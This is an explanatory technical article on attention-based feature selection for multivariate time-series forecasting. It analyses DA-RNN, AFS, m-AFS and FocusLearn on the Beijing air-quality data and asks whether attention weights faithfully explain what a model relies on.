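# Attention-based feature selection for multivariate time series, and what it explains about a model

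## Background: time series, recurrent networks, attention and feature selection

Attention-based feature selection is a technique in which a neural network learns a weight for each input variable during training and keeps only the variables with the largest weights. Engineers apply it to data with many series recorded side by side, such as readings from weather stations, hospital monitors or stock exchanges. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives feature selection three aims: more accurate predictors, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. Papers on attention-based models often also present the selected variables as an explanation of what the model relies on. But "relies on" has several meanings, and a weight that fits one of them may have little to do with the others.

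### A forecasting problem

*Beijing Multi-Site Air Quality* (Chen, 2017), a public data set on air pollution, is a convenient example. It has one row for every hour from March 2013 to February 2017 at each of 12 monitoring sites, 420,768 rows in all. Each row holds the concentrations of six pollutants (fine particles or PM2.5, coarser particles or PM10, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and ozone) and six weather readings (temperature, pressure, dew point, rain, wind direction and wind speed). Suppose the task is to use the past day's readings at one site to estimate the PM2.5 level there 24 hours from now.

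The twelve readings at hour $t$ form a vector $\mathbf{x}_t = (x_t^1, \dots, x_t^{12})$. The sequence of these vectors is a multivariate time series, which means several variables recorded together over time. A lag is a past value of a variable, so carbon monoxide at lag 3 is the reading from three hours earlier. A forecast is the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ of a value that nobody has measured yet. The inputs include past values of PM2.5 itself, and in most forecasting problems of this sort the target's own past is a very good predictor.

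A modeller can flatten the day into 24 × 12 = 288 separate inputs or feed it to a network hour by hour. In the flat layout, a "selected feature" may be a single reading, such as wind speed at lag 7, while in the hour-by-hour layout it is usually a whole series. Guyon and Elisseeff use "variable" for the raw input and "feature" for something constructed from it, but they use the words interchangeably where the difference doesn't matter, as does most of the later literature.

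### How a recurrent network mixes its inputs

A recurrent network takes the hour-by-hour route. It carries forward a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at each step. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, write the simplest version as

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sigma\left(W^{in}\mathbf{x}_t + W^{rec}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state at hour $t$, the matrices $W^{in}$ and $W^{rec}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve, often one that squashes its input into a narrow range. After the last hour an output layer turns the final hidden state into the forecast.

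Written out for a single component $j$ of the hidden state, the update is

$$h_t^j = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{12} W^{in}_{jk}\,x_t^k + \sum_i W^{rec}_{ji}\,h_{t-1}^i + b_j\Big).$$

The first sum runs over all twelve variables. The second runs over every component of the previous hidden state, each of which already combines all twelve variables from earlier hours. Ordinary training almost never sets weights to exactly zero, so a component will almost never depend on only one variable, such as carbon monoxide or wind.

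A toy component shows what information this mixing loses. Suppose its value is $\tanh(0.5 \times \text{CO} - 0.5 \times \text{wind speed})$, with both readings in standard deviations from their average. The value is 0.46 for an hour when carbon monoxide is one standard deviation above average and wind speed is average. It is also 0.46 for an hour when carbon monoxide is average and wind speed is one standard deviation below average. Someone who sees only the 0.46 cannot tell which of the two happened.

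The networks in common use are more elaborate. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell $\mathbf{s}_t$ and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf{u}_t = \tanh(W_u[\mathbf{h}_{t-1};\mathbf{x}_t] + \mathbf{b}_u), \qquad \mathbf{s}_t = \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{s}_{t-1}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{s}_t) \odot \mathbf{o}_t.$$

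Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $[\mathbf{h}_{t-1};\mathbf{x}_t]$ stacks the old hidden state on top of the new readings. The forget gate $\mathbf{f}_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $\mathbf{i}_t$ sets how much of the new material $\mathbf{u}_t$ is added, and the output gate $\mathbf{o}_t$ sets how much is passed to the rest of the network. Because the cell adds up contributions over time, the training signal fades less over long series. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler design without a separate cell. Both designs still mix the input variables, because they compute every gate from the same stacked vector.

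In *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) argue that recurrent networks "blindly blend" all variables into the hidden state. They conclude that attention weights on such states are biased measures of a variable's importance. They propose an LSTM that reserves a separate block of the hidden state for each variable.

### Attention over hours and attention over variables

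Attention is a way of computing a weighted combination in which the weights themselves depend on the data. The network first gives each item a score $e_i$, then converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}.$$

If carbon monoxide, wind speed and rain have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights always add up to 1 and are never exactly zero, although sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, can produce exact zeros. Each weight also depends on the other variables' scores. If the score for rain rose from 0 to 2, the weight on carbon monoxide would drop from 0.67 to 0.42, even though its own score had not changed.

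In Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the scores are dot products of two sets of learned vectors, the queries $Q$ and keys $K$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which combine a third set of vectors, the values $V$. The whole operation is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{D_k})\,V$, where $D_k$ is the number of entries in each key.

The meaning of an attention weight depends on what it multiplies. Most early attention mechanisms for recurrent networks assigned weights to time steps. The network multiplies the hidden states $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_T$ by these weights and adds them into one summary vector, $\mathbf{c} = \sum_i \beta_i \mathbf{h}_i$. A large $\beta_i$ on the state at 3 a.m. indicates at most that this state had a large influence. It cannot separate the influence of wind from that of carbon monoxide, because the state mixes them, or isolate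 the influence of 3 a.m., because the state also contains information from earlier hours.

Attention over variables works on the inputs, before the mixing. Qin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, introduced a well-known version in a model they named DA-RNN, which has an input attention over variables followed by an attention over time steps. For series $k$ at time $t$ the input attention computes

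$$e_t^k = \mathbf{v}_e^\top \tanh\left(W_e[\mathbf{h}_{t-1};\mathbf{s}_{t-1}] + U_e\mathbf{x}^k\right), \qquad \alpha_t^k = \text{softmax}_k(e_t^1, \dots, e_t^n).$$

The softmax runs over the scores of all $n$ series and gives series $k$ the weight $\alpha_t^k$. The vector $\mathbf{x}^k$ holds all $T$ values of series $k$ in the window, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ and $\mathbf{s}_{t-1}$ are the LSTM's hidden and cell states from the previous step, and $\mathbf{v}_e$, $W_e$ and $U_e$ are learned. The network multiplies each reading by its weight and passes $(\alpha_t^1 x_t^1, \dots, \alpha_t^n x_t^n)$ to the LSTM in place of the raw readings.

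Under this equation, the weights change from hour to hour and from window to window, so DA-RNN has no single weight for carbon monoxide. The learned parameters have no index $k$, so two series get different weights only because their values differ, and the network has no other information about which instrument produced each series. Every series enters the denominator of the softmax, so a change in the carbon monoxide readings also shifts the weights on the other eleven variables. A series with a tiny weight can still change the forecast this way.

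Qin and colleagues tested the input attention by predicting the NASDAQ 100 index from 81 stock prices and 81 noise series, which they made by randomly shuffling the price series. At the encoder step they plotted, the network gave larger weights to the real prices than to the shuffled ones, and they saw similar patterns at other steps. The network's mean absolute error was 0.28 with the noise series and 0.22 without them, which they call comparable. The result is encouraging, but the test is easy because minute-by-minute stock prices move smoothly while shuffled ones jump about. A network could therefore separate the two groups by the shape of their curves without learning which stocks matter for the index.

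*TSEM* (Pham, Kuestenmacher and Ploeger, 2022) traces a line of related models from RETAIN through DA-RNN to later designs. RETAIN applies attention in reverse time order to emphasise recent steps. The later designs split the attention over variables into two phases or run it in parallel with the attention over time.

### Ways of selecting variables

Long before attention, statisticians had sorted feature selection methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods. A filter scores variables before any predictor is trained, for instance by their correlation with tomorrow's PM2.5, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A wrapper trains the predictor on different subsets of variables and keeps the subset that predicts best. Embedded methods, which include attention-based selection, select variables while training a single predictor, as a decision tree does when it chooses which variable to split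 on.

Embedded selection is attractive mostly because it takes less computation than a wrapper. Grillmeyer, Hadry and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Wind and Solar Power Prediction with Efficient Wrapper-based Feature Selection*, give $0.5(N-n)(1+N+n)$ as the number of models that a common greedy wrapper must train to reduce $N$ features to $n$. Reducing the twelve Beijing variables to five takes 63 models, and reducing the 288 lagged inputs to ten takes 41,561. In their experiments on a wind turbine and a solar plant, however, wrappers overall found better-performing feature sets than filters or the built-in importance scores of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees.

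All these methods look for useful variables, and Guyon and Elisseeff warn that useful is not the same as relevant. A good subset may leave out a relevant variable because another one already carries its information. In Guo and colleagues' Beijing data, for example, dew point and pressure both relate to PM2.5 and to each other. Their network ranked pressure high and dew point low, and they explain that one of the two was enough for an accurate forecast. Dew point's low rank therefore does not mean that it is irrelevant to air pollution. Variables can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a case with two classes of points placed at alternate corners of a square, where neither coordinate alone separates the classes but the two together separate them easily. A filter that scores one variable at a time would discard both.

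Methods in any of these families can use soft weighting, which multiplies every variable by a number and keeps them all, or hard selection, which keeps some variables and removes the rest. A later layer can undo a small weight, for example by multiplying a reading weighted by 0.01 by 100, but it cannot recover a reading that was removed. Both approaches can use a mask, which is a vector of weights multiplied into the inputs, where a zero removes an input.

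The other distinction is between global selection, which uses one subset of variables for all data, and per-example selection, where the subset may change from case to case. *DIWIFT* (2022), a method for tabular data, writes the choice as a matrix $S$ with a row for each case and a column for each variable, where $S_{ik}=1$ if variable $k$ is selected for case $i$. Under global selection all rows are identical. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) notes that per-example selection can strictly outperform any fixed subset of the same size. For example, wind direction may be useful only on windy days. With per-example selection, however, no single list of variables describes the model. *ProtoGate* (2023), a network for biomedical data, computes a global and a per-example mask together. For one sample from a colon data set, the per-example mask dropped feature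 828, which the global mask had kept, and recovered feature 1355, which the global mask had dropped.

In these terms DA-RNN does soft, per-example weighting, and an ordinary wrapper does hard, global selection.

### Additive models and shape functions

Selection narrows the inputs but does not show what the predictor does with them. An additive model makes that part visible by construction. Its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable:

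$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i).$$

Here $g$ is a fixed link function (in plain regression it leaves its input unchanged), $\beta$ is a baseline, and each $f_i$ is a shape function, a curve that shows how variable $i$ raises or lowers the output. By convention, each $f_i$ averages zero, which fixes its vertical position. Otherwise, one could raise one curve by 10 and lower another by 10 without changing any forecast. In a neural additive model, each $f_i$ is a small neural network.

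Suppose the baseline is 80 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre. According to their curves, today's carbon monoxide reading adds 35 and the wind speed subtracts 30, while the other terms cancel. The forecast is 80 + 35 − 30 = 85, with no further computation. A plot of the curves therefore describes the model exactly, whereas most explanation methods only approximate it.

No term in an additive model may depend on two variables at once. Such a model can't represent a north wind that cleans the air only when it blows hard, unless someone adds an input that combines direction and speed. *FocusLearn* (Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) combines a recurrent selector with an additive predictor and trains the resulting model on the Beijing data. The model's curves help to distinguish the meanings of "relies on".

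### Four questions inside "what the model relies on"

Someone who asks what the pollution model relies on may want to know any of these:

1. Which inputs can affect the output at all?
2. How much does each one affect it?
3. In what way does it affect it: upwards or downwards, steadily or only past some threshold?
4. Does the input cause the outcome in the world?

Input $k$ can affect a model's output if two sets of readings that differ only in $k$ produce different forecasts. If hard selection removes the dew point, and the dew point does not reach the deployed model some other way, it cannot change a forecast. But a selected input may still have little effect. Su and colleagues' network selected ten inputs for the Beijing task, including ozone, rain and the hour of the day, yet they report that the curves for these three contribute almost nothing to the predicted PM2.5.

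The size of an input's effect on a forecast is harder to establish than its existence, because the size depends on how it is measured. The measure could be the average change in the forecast when carbon monoxide changes by one unit, the largest change over carbon monoxide's whole range, or the loss of accuracy when its readings are missing. In a dry city, rain might rank last among the inputs by average effect but near the top on the few wet days. An attention weight is not defined by any of these measures, so a claim that it tracks one of them needs a proof or an experiment.

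A list of selected variables does not show the direction of each variable's effect, which needs at least a sign, or its shape, which needs a curve. In Su and colleagues' plots, the contribution of carbon monoxide rises overall, with large variation. The contribution of sulphur dioxide also rises, but falls once the concentration passes 320 micrograms per cubic metre. They add that the data are already sparse above 100, so this fall in the model's output is poor evidence about the air itself.

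Inspecting the network cannot show what causes Beijing's pollution. Engines and stoves emit both carbon monoxide and fine particles, so the level of one helps predict the level of the other. If a device removed only the carbon monoxide from the city's air, the model would forecast fewer particles even though their level had not changed. This limitation is acceptable for forecasting, but not for choosing pollution controls from the list of selected variables.

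### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model can be accurate, convincing, both or neither. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the usual terms for these properties: faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. For a list of selected variables, faithfulness comes down to how accurately the list identifies what the output depends on.

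People tend to check whether a ranking is plausible and believe they have checked whether it is faithful to the network. Guo and colleagues, for example, found that their network's ranking for Beijing agreed with an earlier study of the city's air, in which strong wind brings in fresh air, and rain and snow relate to air quality. This agreement makes the ranking plausible, but a network that relied on an accidental pattern in the data could have come with the same ranking. A faithful ranking from a badly trained network would look strange to a meteorologist because it would reflect what the network had wrongly learned.

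Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could already see how the model works would not need the explanation. They do not accept better user performance as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg think claims that a model is inherently interpretable also need testing, and they give the example of attention, which was considered inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on this. They want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something and a determined critic will always find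 a counterexample.

The usual test of faithfulness is to alter the inputs. Removing the inputs that an explanation ranks as important should change the output, and removing the low-ranked ones should not. *NVExplain* (2026) applies this test to forecasting by replacing the top-ranked lags with their average over the data set, measuring how far the forecast moves, and reporting the share of forecast horizons that pass. Attention rankings passed at 54.2% of horizons on a weather data set, against 7.4% for a random ranking, but at only 13.3% on exchange rates, against 17.3% for a random ranking. These figures are a rough guide, because they come from rankings of lags rather than variables and because a window containing substituted averages may be unlike any in the training data, but they suggest that the faithfulness of attention varies with the data.

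There is no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test uses a proxy with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders, and attributes this to differences in what they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. A faithfulness score for a set of selected variables is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

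## How FocusLearn and its predecessors select variables during training

DA-RNN, the input-attention network of Qin and colleagues, gives every variable a weight but removes none, and its weights change over time. Getting one short list of variables from such a network requires reducing the changing weights to a single ranking and choosing a cutoff. AFS and m-AFS, two methods that share an author, average the weights to produce the ranking and apply the cutoff after training. FocusLearn applies the cutoff during training and passes the remaining variables to an additive model.

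### AFS: a select-or-not network for each variable

Gui, Ge and Hu (2019), in *AFS*, describe a network for ordinary tables of data. It has an attention module, which computes the weights, and a learning module, which predicts from the weighted inputs. The attention module first compresses each case into a short vector. If the matrix $X$ has a row for each variable and a column for each case, this step is

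$$E = \tanh(X^\top W_1 + \mathbf{b}_1).$$

Every variable also has a shallow network of its own. It reads $E$ and produces two numbers, $p^k$ in favour of selecting variable $k$ and $n^k$ against. A softmax over these two numbers gives the weight:

$$a^k = \frac{\exp(p^k)}{\exp(p^k) + \exp(n^k)}.$$

If carbon monoxide has $p = 2$ and $n = 1$, its weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73.

Gui and colleagues decided against the more common softmax across all variables because it gives most of them very small weights, and because noise can cause an irrelevant variable to get a large one. In their equation, the weights do not have to add up to a fixed total, so all twelve Beijing variables could have a weight of 0.9 at once. The weights are still not independent, because every small network takes the same vector $E$ as input, and all variables contribute to $E$. A change in the carbon monoxide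 readings can therefore shift the weight on wind speed.

The network multiplies each reading by its weight, $G = X \odot A$, and passes the result to the learning module. The prediction error then trains both modules together. Because of the multiplication, the weight $a^k$ affects the prediction only through the readings of variable $k$.

After training, Gui and colleagues average the weights over all $m$ cases:

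$$s^k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^k.$$

Averaging turns the soft, per-example weights into one global ranking, but it can hide a variable that matters mainly in some examples. Suppose wind direction gets a weight of 0.9 on windy days, which make up a quarter of all days, and 0.1 on the rest. Its average is 0.30, so a variable with a weight of 0.35 every day would rank above it. A cutoff between the two would remove wind direction, even though the network used it heavily on windy days.

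Two options in the design affect what the weights describe. The learning module can be a pretrained model, and one variant freezes that model and trains only the attention module. The weights then reflect what suits this particular model, including any biases it already had. For small data sets, Gui and colleagues first train the attention module to reproduce the scores of another selection method, such as the Fisher score, then train it on the real target. A ranking from this variant starts as a copy of the other method's ranking, and with little data it may not change much.

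### m-AFS: separate weights for variables and time steps

AFS would treat the 288 lagged Beijing inputs as 288 unrelated columns. *A Multiattention-Based Supervised Feature Selection Method for Multivariate Time Series* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces m-AFS, which keeps the inputs in a grid of variables and hours. One attention module processes all variables at a single time step, and another processes the whole window of a single variable. The two modules run in parallel because a sequential arrangement had trouble converging.

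For time step $j$, with the readings of all variables in the vector $\mathbf{t}_j$, the attention over variables is

$$\mathbf{p}^j = W_p^j\,\mathbf{t}_j + \mathbf{b}_p^j, \qquad \mathbf{a}_V^j = \text{softmax}\left(\tanh(W_n^j\,\mathbf{p}^j + \mathbf{b}_n^j)\right).$$

The attention over time applies similar transformations to each variable's window. Stacking the results gives two matrices of the same size, $A_V$ for variables and $A_T$ for time steps, which the network multiplies entry by entry and applies to the inputs:

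$$A = A_V \odot A_T, \qquad G = A \odot X.$$

Suppose carbon monoxide has a weight of 0.30 among the variables at lag 3, and lag 3 has a weight of 0.20 within the carbon monoxide series. The pair's score is the product of the two weights, 0.06. If all the weights were equal, the score would be 1/12 × 1/24, or about 0.0035. Because m-AFS scores each combination of variable and lag, it can keep carbon monoxide at lag 3 and drop it at lag 20.

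Under Cao and colleagues' equation, attention cannot set any coefficient to exactly zero, although they suggest it can do so for many. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so within a time step no variable's weight can be more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times another's. With twelve variables, each weight in $A_V$ lies between roughly 0.01 and 0.40. The method therefore does soft weighting, and removing a variable requires a separate step.

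They make that cut after training. Because the network trains on batches, the weights from any one batch are a poor guide to the whole data set, so they run the trained network over all $D$ cases and average:

$$F = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} A_i.$$

They then keep the top few per cent of the variable-lag pairs and train a random forest only on those, partly to avoid using the same method for both selection and testing. The model that makes the final predictions in their experiments therefore contains no attention. The averaged weights describe the network used to select the forest's inputs, and the forest may use those inputs quite differently.

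Both methods compute their weights from the inputs, before any recurrent layer mixes the time steps. Even when m-AFS uses an LSTM as its learning module, the LSTM comes after the weighting, so a weight on carbon monoxide at lag 3 multiplies exactly that reading.

### FocusLearn: from the LSTM to a weight for each variable

FocusLearn first appeared, under the name Attention Modular Networks, in *Modular Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez, 2023). Su and colleagues presented it as FocusLearn at the neural network conference IJCNN in 2024. The fullest account is Su's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Time Series Data with Interpretable Modular Neural Networks* (2025).

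Su and colleagues object that in AFS and m-AFS only the attention module is interpretable, while the learning module, which makes the predictions, is opaque. FocusLearn replaces the learning module with an additive model. They say it differs from AFS, m-AFS and TabNet (a network for tabular data that selects inputs with sparse masks) by taking the weights from a recurrent network rather than from the inputs.

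FocusLearn uses a recurrent network because hidden states hold a richer representation of the data than raw readings do. Su had compared two earlier forecasting networks, one with attention on the inputs and the other with attention on the hidden states of an LSTM. The hidden-state version had a lower percentage error on the Beijing data and higher accuracy on brain recordings, but it did worse on an energy data set and was 0.1 percentage points behind on Australian weather. It also had a second LSTM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of where the attention is placed. The comparison also covers only accuracy. A richer hidden state mixes the variables more thoroughly, which may improve a forecast but also make it harder to attribute that forecast to any single variable.

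FocusLearn first runs the inputs through an LSTM (a GRU or a bidirectional LSTM can take its place). It then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average over all hidden units from each unit and divides the result by their standard deviation. This steadies training and also mixes the hidden units a little more, since each normalised unit depends on all the others.

Next comes a modified form of multi-head attention. The ordinary form runs several attention operations, or heads, side by side, each with its own learned projections. Su and colleagues cite earlier work for the point that weights from such heads do not indicate the importance of any one variable, because each head combines different values. They therefore assign one head to each variable. In the notation of the thesis, head $i$ computes

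$$AH_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_iW_i^Q\,(K_iW_i^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_iW_i^V,$$

where $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ all come from $H_i$, the hidden state that Su assigns to variable $i$. Pooling then averages the head's output over the $L$ time steps, and a softmax across the variables produces the final weights:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} AH_i^t, \qquad F_i = \frac{\exp(w_i)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j)}.$$

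In its pooling step, the 2023 paper by Su and colleagues averages $W_{AH}$, the learned matrix that combines the heads. In the thesis, Su writes that this matrix would not indicate the importance of a particular variable and averages the heads' outputs instead. $W_{AH}$ is a set of trained parameters, the same for every hour of data, while the heads' outputs change with the readings. Neither version passes attention weights in the usual sense to the softmax. A head's output is a weighted combination of values, so it can be large because the values are large, however the weights inside the head are distributed. "Attention weight" is the standard name for $F_i$ in this literature, but $F_i$ is more literally a normalised score computed from the output of an attention layer.

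### The top-n cut and the small networks

FocusLearn keeps the $n$ variables with the largest $F_i$. It multiplies the original input by a binary mask with ones at their positions and zeros elsewhere.

In an example with $n = 2$, carbon monoxide, pressure, dew point and rain have made-up scores $w_i$ of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.46 and 1.11, which add up to 13.67, so the weights are about 0.54, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.08. The mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), which keeps carbon monoxide and pressure, the two variables with the largest weights. It drops rain and dew point, although dew point's weight is only 0.02 smaller than that of pressure.

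The resulting list, "carbon monoxide and pressure", doesn't show how close the decision was. If the score for dew point rose by slightly more than 0.1, dew point would replace pressure. In Guo and colleagues' Beijing data, pressure and dew point carried overlapping information, so a model might forecast about equally well with either. The network's random starting values could then determine which one appears in the explanation.

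The modeller can fix $n$, the number of variables kept, in advance or tune it for accuracy. Su and colleagues used ten for all four of their main data sets, which had between 14 and 21 inputs. The method then keeps ten variables regardless of how many are useful. For example, in brain recordings used to predict whether a person's eyes were open or closed, it kept ten of the 14 electrodes. According to the final model's curves, T7 was the most important of these, two others contributed very little, and the remaining seven contributed almost nothing.

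For each variable that survives the cut, FocusLearn trains a small network that takes this variable as its only input. Here the weights have a second use. Su and colleagues start each small network with random first-layer weights $W_{\text{init},i}$ and scale them by $F_i$:

$$W_{\text{mod},i} = W_{\text{init},i}\,F_i, \qquad \text{first-layer output} = \text{ReLU}\left((x_i - b)\,W_{\text{mod},i}\right).$$

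ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned shift. In the example, the first-layer weights for carbon monoxide start out about 2.7 times as large as those for pressure, so carbon monoxide's network begins with a steeper curve. A few more layers follow, and the model adds the outputs of the small networks to get its forecast.

During training the system makes two forecasts at once. One, $\hat{y}_{\text{mod}}$, is the sum of the small networks. For the other, $\hat{y}_{\text{att}}$, it sends the weights $F$ through a ReLU and one fully connected layer. The total loss is the sum of the two errors, which for a regression task is

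$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \hat{y}_{\text{att},i}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - \hat{y}_{\text{mod},i}\right)^2,$$

with $N$ now standing for the number of cases. Classification tasks use cross-entropy in place of the squared error.

### What remains after training

FocusLearn needs all of these parts for training, but only the small networks for prediction. Su calls this arrangement dual paths. Once the variables are chosen, the LSTM, the attention layer and the second forecast drop out, and the deployed model (the part that computes predictions in use) is an ordinary additive model with one term for each variable in the selected set $S$:

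$$\hat{y} = \beta + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_i).$$

For Beijing the ten inputs are carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, ozone, temperature, dew point, rain, wind direction, year, month and hour.

Su argues that the additive part is not a surrogate (a simple model fitted afterwards to imitate a complicated one). That seems right. A surrogate's explanation can be wrong about the model it imitates, but here the small networks are the model. However, the argument covers only the curves. The attention weights belong to the discarded part of the system, so they can't be used to explain how the deployed model computes its output.

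A forecast depends only on the product of each attention weight $F_i$ and the matching first-layer weight, so models with different attention weights can make the same predictions. For example, the product is 1 whether $F_i$ is 0.5 and the first-layer weight is 2, or $F_i$ is 0.1 and the first-layer weight is 10. The two models give identical forecasts for every input, although one attention weight is five times as large as the other. The attention weights influence where training starts and perhaps where it ends up, but they don't determine the forecast on their own. This fits the flat curves for ozone, rain and the hour of the day in the Beijing model, all of which had weights large enough to pass the cut.

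A removed variable has no term in the sum, so changing the readings in its column cannot change the forecast. But the physical quantity it measures may still affect the forecast through another column. Su and colleagues also applied FocusLearn to hearing aid data, where two of the inputs, the modulation index and the signal-to-noise ratio, are calculated from the sound pressure level. A model without the sound pressure column would still respond to sound pressure through those two inputs.

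The deployed model does not include the LSTM, so it has no memory of earlier inputs. Each small network takes a single number, so the model can use past values only if the modeller enters them as separate inputs. For the hearing aids, Su and colleagues entered two consecutive days of data to predict use on the following day. Usage on each of the two days has its own curve, and the later day's curve reaches a higher maximum contribution, 0.1 against 0.05. Because the model only adds these curves, the effect of one day cannot depend on the day before. Any patterns over time that the LSTM learned can influence only which variables stay and how their networks start. Su and colleagues also tried a version that kept all components, including the LSTM, in the prediction path, and it was less accurate on all four data sets.

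### Whether the subset is fixed

These conclusions hold only if the subset and the weights $F$ stay fixed once the model is in use. If the system recomputed them for each new batch, it would need the LSTM and the attention layer, which both read every variable. A change in dew point could then remove pressure from the model or rescale the curve for carbon monoxide, even if dew point had no term of its own. The forecast for one hour might also depend on which other hours were in the same batch.

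Su's description of the prediction path implies that the subset of variables is fixed, since the path leaves out the only components that could compute a new one. What happens during training is less clear. In the thesis, the heads' outputs have one dimension for time, one for the cases in a batch and one for the variables. The pooling step averages over time, which leaves a separate set of weights for each case. Each set could have a different top ten, yet Su builds a single mask and a single group of small networks. Some step must reduce the many sets of weights to one subset, but neither the paper nor the thesis describes it.

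The usage instructions for the public code also don't settle whether the selection can differ between cases or batches. To draw the plots, Su and colleagues pass the training data through the trained model, retrieve the top variables and their weights, and then remove duplicate variables. Both steps would make sense if the selection varied, but they are only weak evidence that it does, because they would do no harm if it were fixed. Tracing the selection in the source code would answer the question, as would recording the selected positions at every training step and again on new data.

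If the subset can change during training, early choices may reinforce themselves. A variable inside the subset has a network that improves with every step, while one outside has an untrained network or none, and would have to replace a variable whose network has already been trained. The first rankings also come from a network whose weights are still close to random. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem in m-AFS by keeping every variable in the network until training is finished and using the whole data set for the ranking.

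### Which loss trains the weights

Gradient descent adjusts a parameter according to how much a small change in it would change the loss. The top-n cut provides no such signal. If the score for dew point in the example rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the mask remains (1, 1, 0, 0), and the error that comes through the mask stays the same. The gradient through the cut is therefore zero until dew point overtakes pressure and the mask jumps, so training the weights requires a gradient from another source.

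The error of the small networks could flow back into $F_i$ through the scaling of the first layers, but only if the system multiplies by $F_i again at every training step rather than once, when it sets the starting values. A weight would then grow when a steeper first layer would improve the forecast. The paper and the thesis can both be read either way. Even if the multiplication is repeated, this error signal covers only variables already in the subset. The score of a removed variable still receives a gradient, because it appears in the denominator of the softmax, but this gradient does not depend on how much the variable's readings would have improved the forecast.

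The other route is the second forecast. Su explains that the extra ReLU and fully connected layer are there so that the LSTM and the attention layer learn during training, which suggests that this is the main source of the signal. But the forecast it produces is an odd one. Softmax weights are always positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and what remains is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{att}} = c + \sum_i v_i F_i,$$

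where $c$ and the $v_i$ are learned. The readings $x_i$ do not appear. To forecast PM2.5 well, the system has to make the weights themselves move up and down with the pollution level, so that a linear formula can read the answer off them. (Under the 2023 description, which pools a fixed matrix, the $F_i$ would be the same for every hour and the formula could produce only a constant.)

A weight can be large without helping this forecast. Suppose there are three variables and the weight on the second is always 0.5. The weight on the first rises from 0.1 on clean days to 0.4 on polluted ones, and the weight on the third falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The formula $20 + 300F_1$ then gives forecasts from 50 to 140 micrograms, which could be perfectly accurate. With $n = 1$, the cut would keep only the second variable, even though its weight never changes and so carries no information about the pollution.

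The example proves that the second loss permits such an outcome, but not that trained networks reach it. The error of the small networks may improve the weights if it is propagated back to them. AFS is less prone to this kind of failure because its weights multiply the readings used to make a single forecast. Lowering the weight on a useful variable shrinks the signal that the learning module receives, though later layers can compensate.

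### How hidden states correspond to variables

FocusLearn's head $i$ is supposed to score variable $i$, which requires a hidden state that belongs to variable $i$. Su states that the final states of the recurrent network have dimensions $N \times s$, for $N$ inputs and $s$ hidden states, and that each $H_i$ corresponds to the input $x_i$. But the equations in both the paper and the thesis are those of an ordinary LSTM, which mixes all inputs and so has no separate hidden state for each variable.

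One could build what Su describes by running a separate LSTM for each variable, or by reserving a block of the hidden state for each, as Guo and colleagues did. Neither appears in the descriptions of FocusLearn, and the reported settings are evidence against equal blocks within one hidden state. Su and colleagues list 64 hidden units for the 14 electrodes and 1,026 for the 21 weather variables, and neither number of units divides evenly by the number of variables. If the figures count the units for each variable separately, the blocks could exist, but the LSTM equations would need a different form.

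In the usage example for the public code, Su and colleagues set 15 attention heads for 15 inputs. This guarantees one score for each variable, but the score labelled carbon monoxide may not depend mainly on carbon monoxide.

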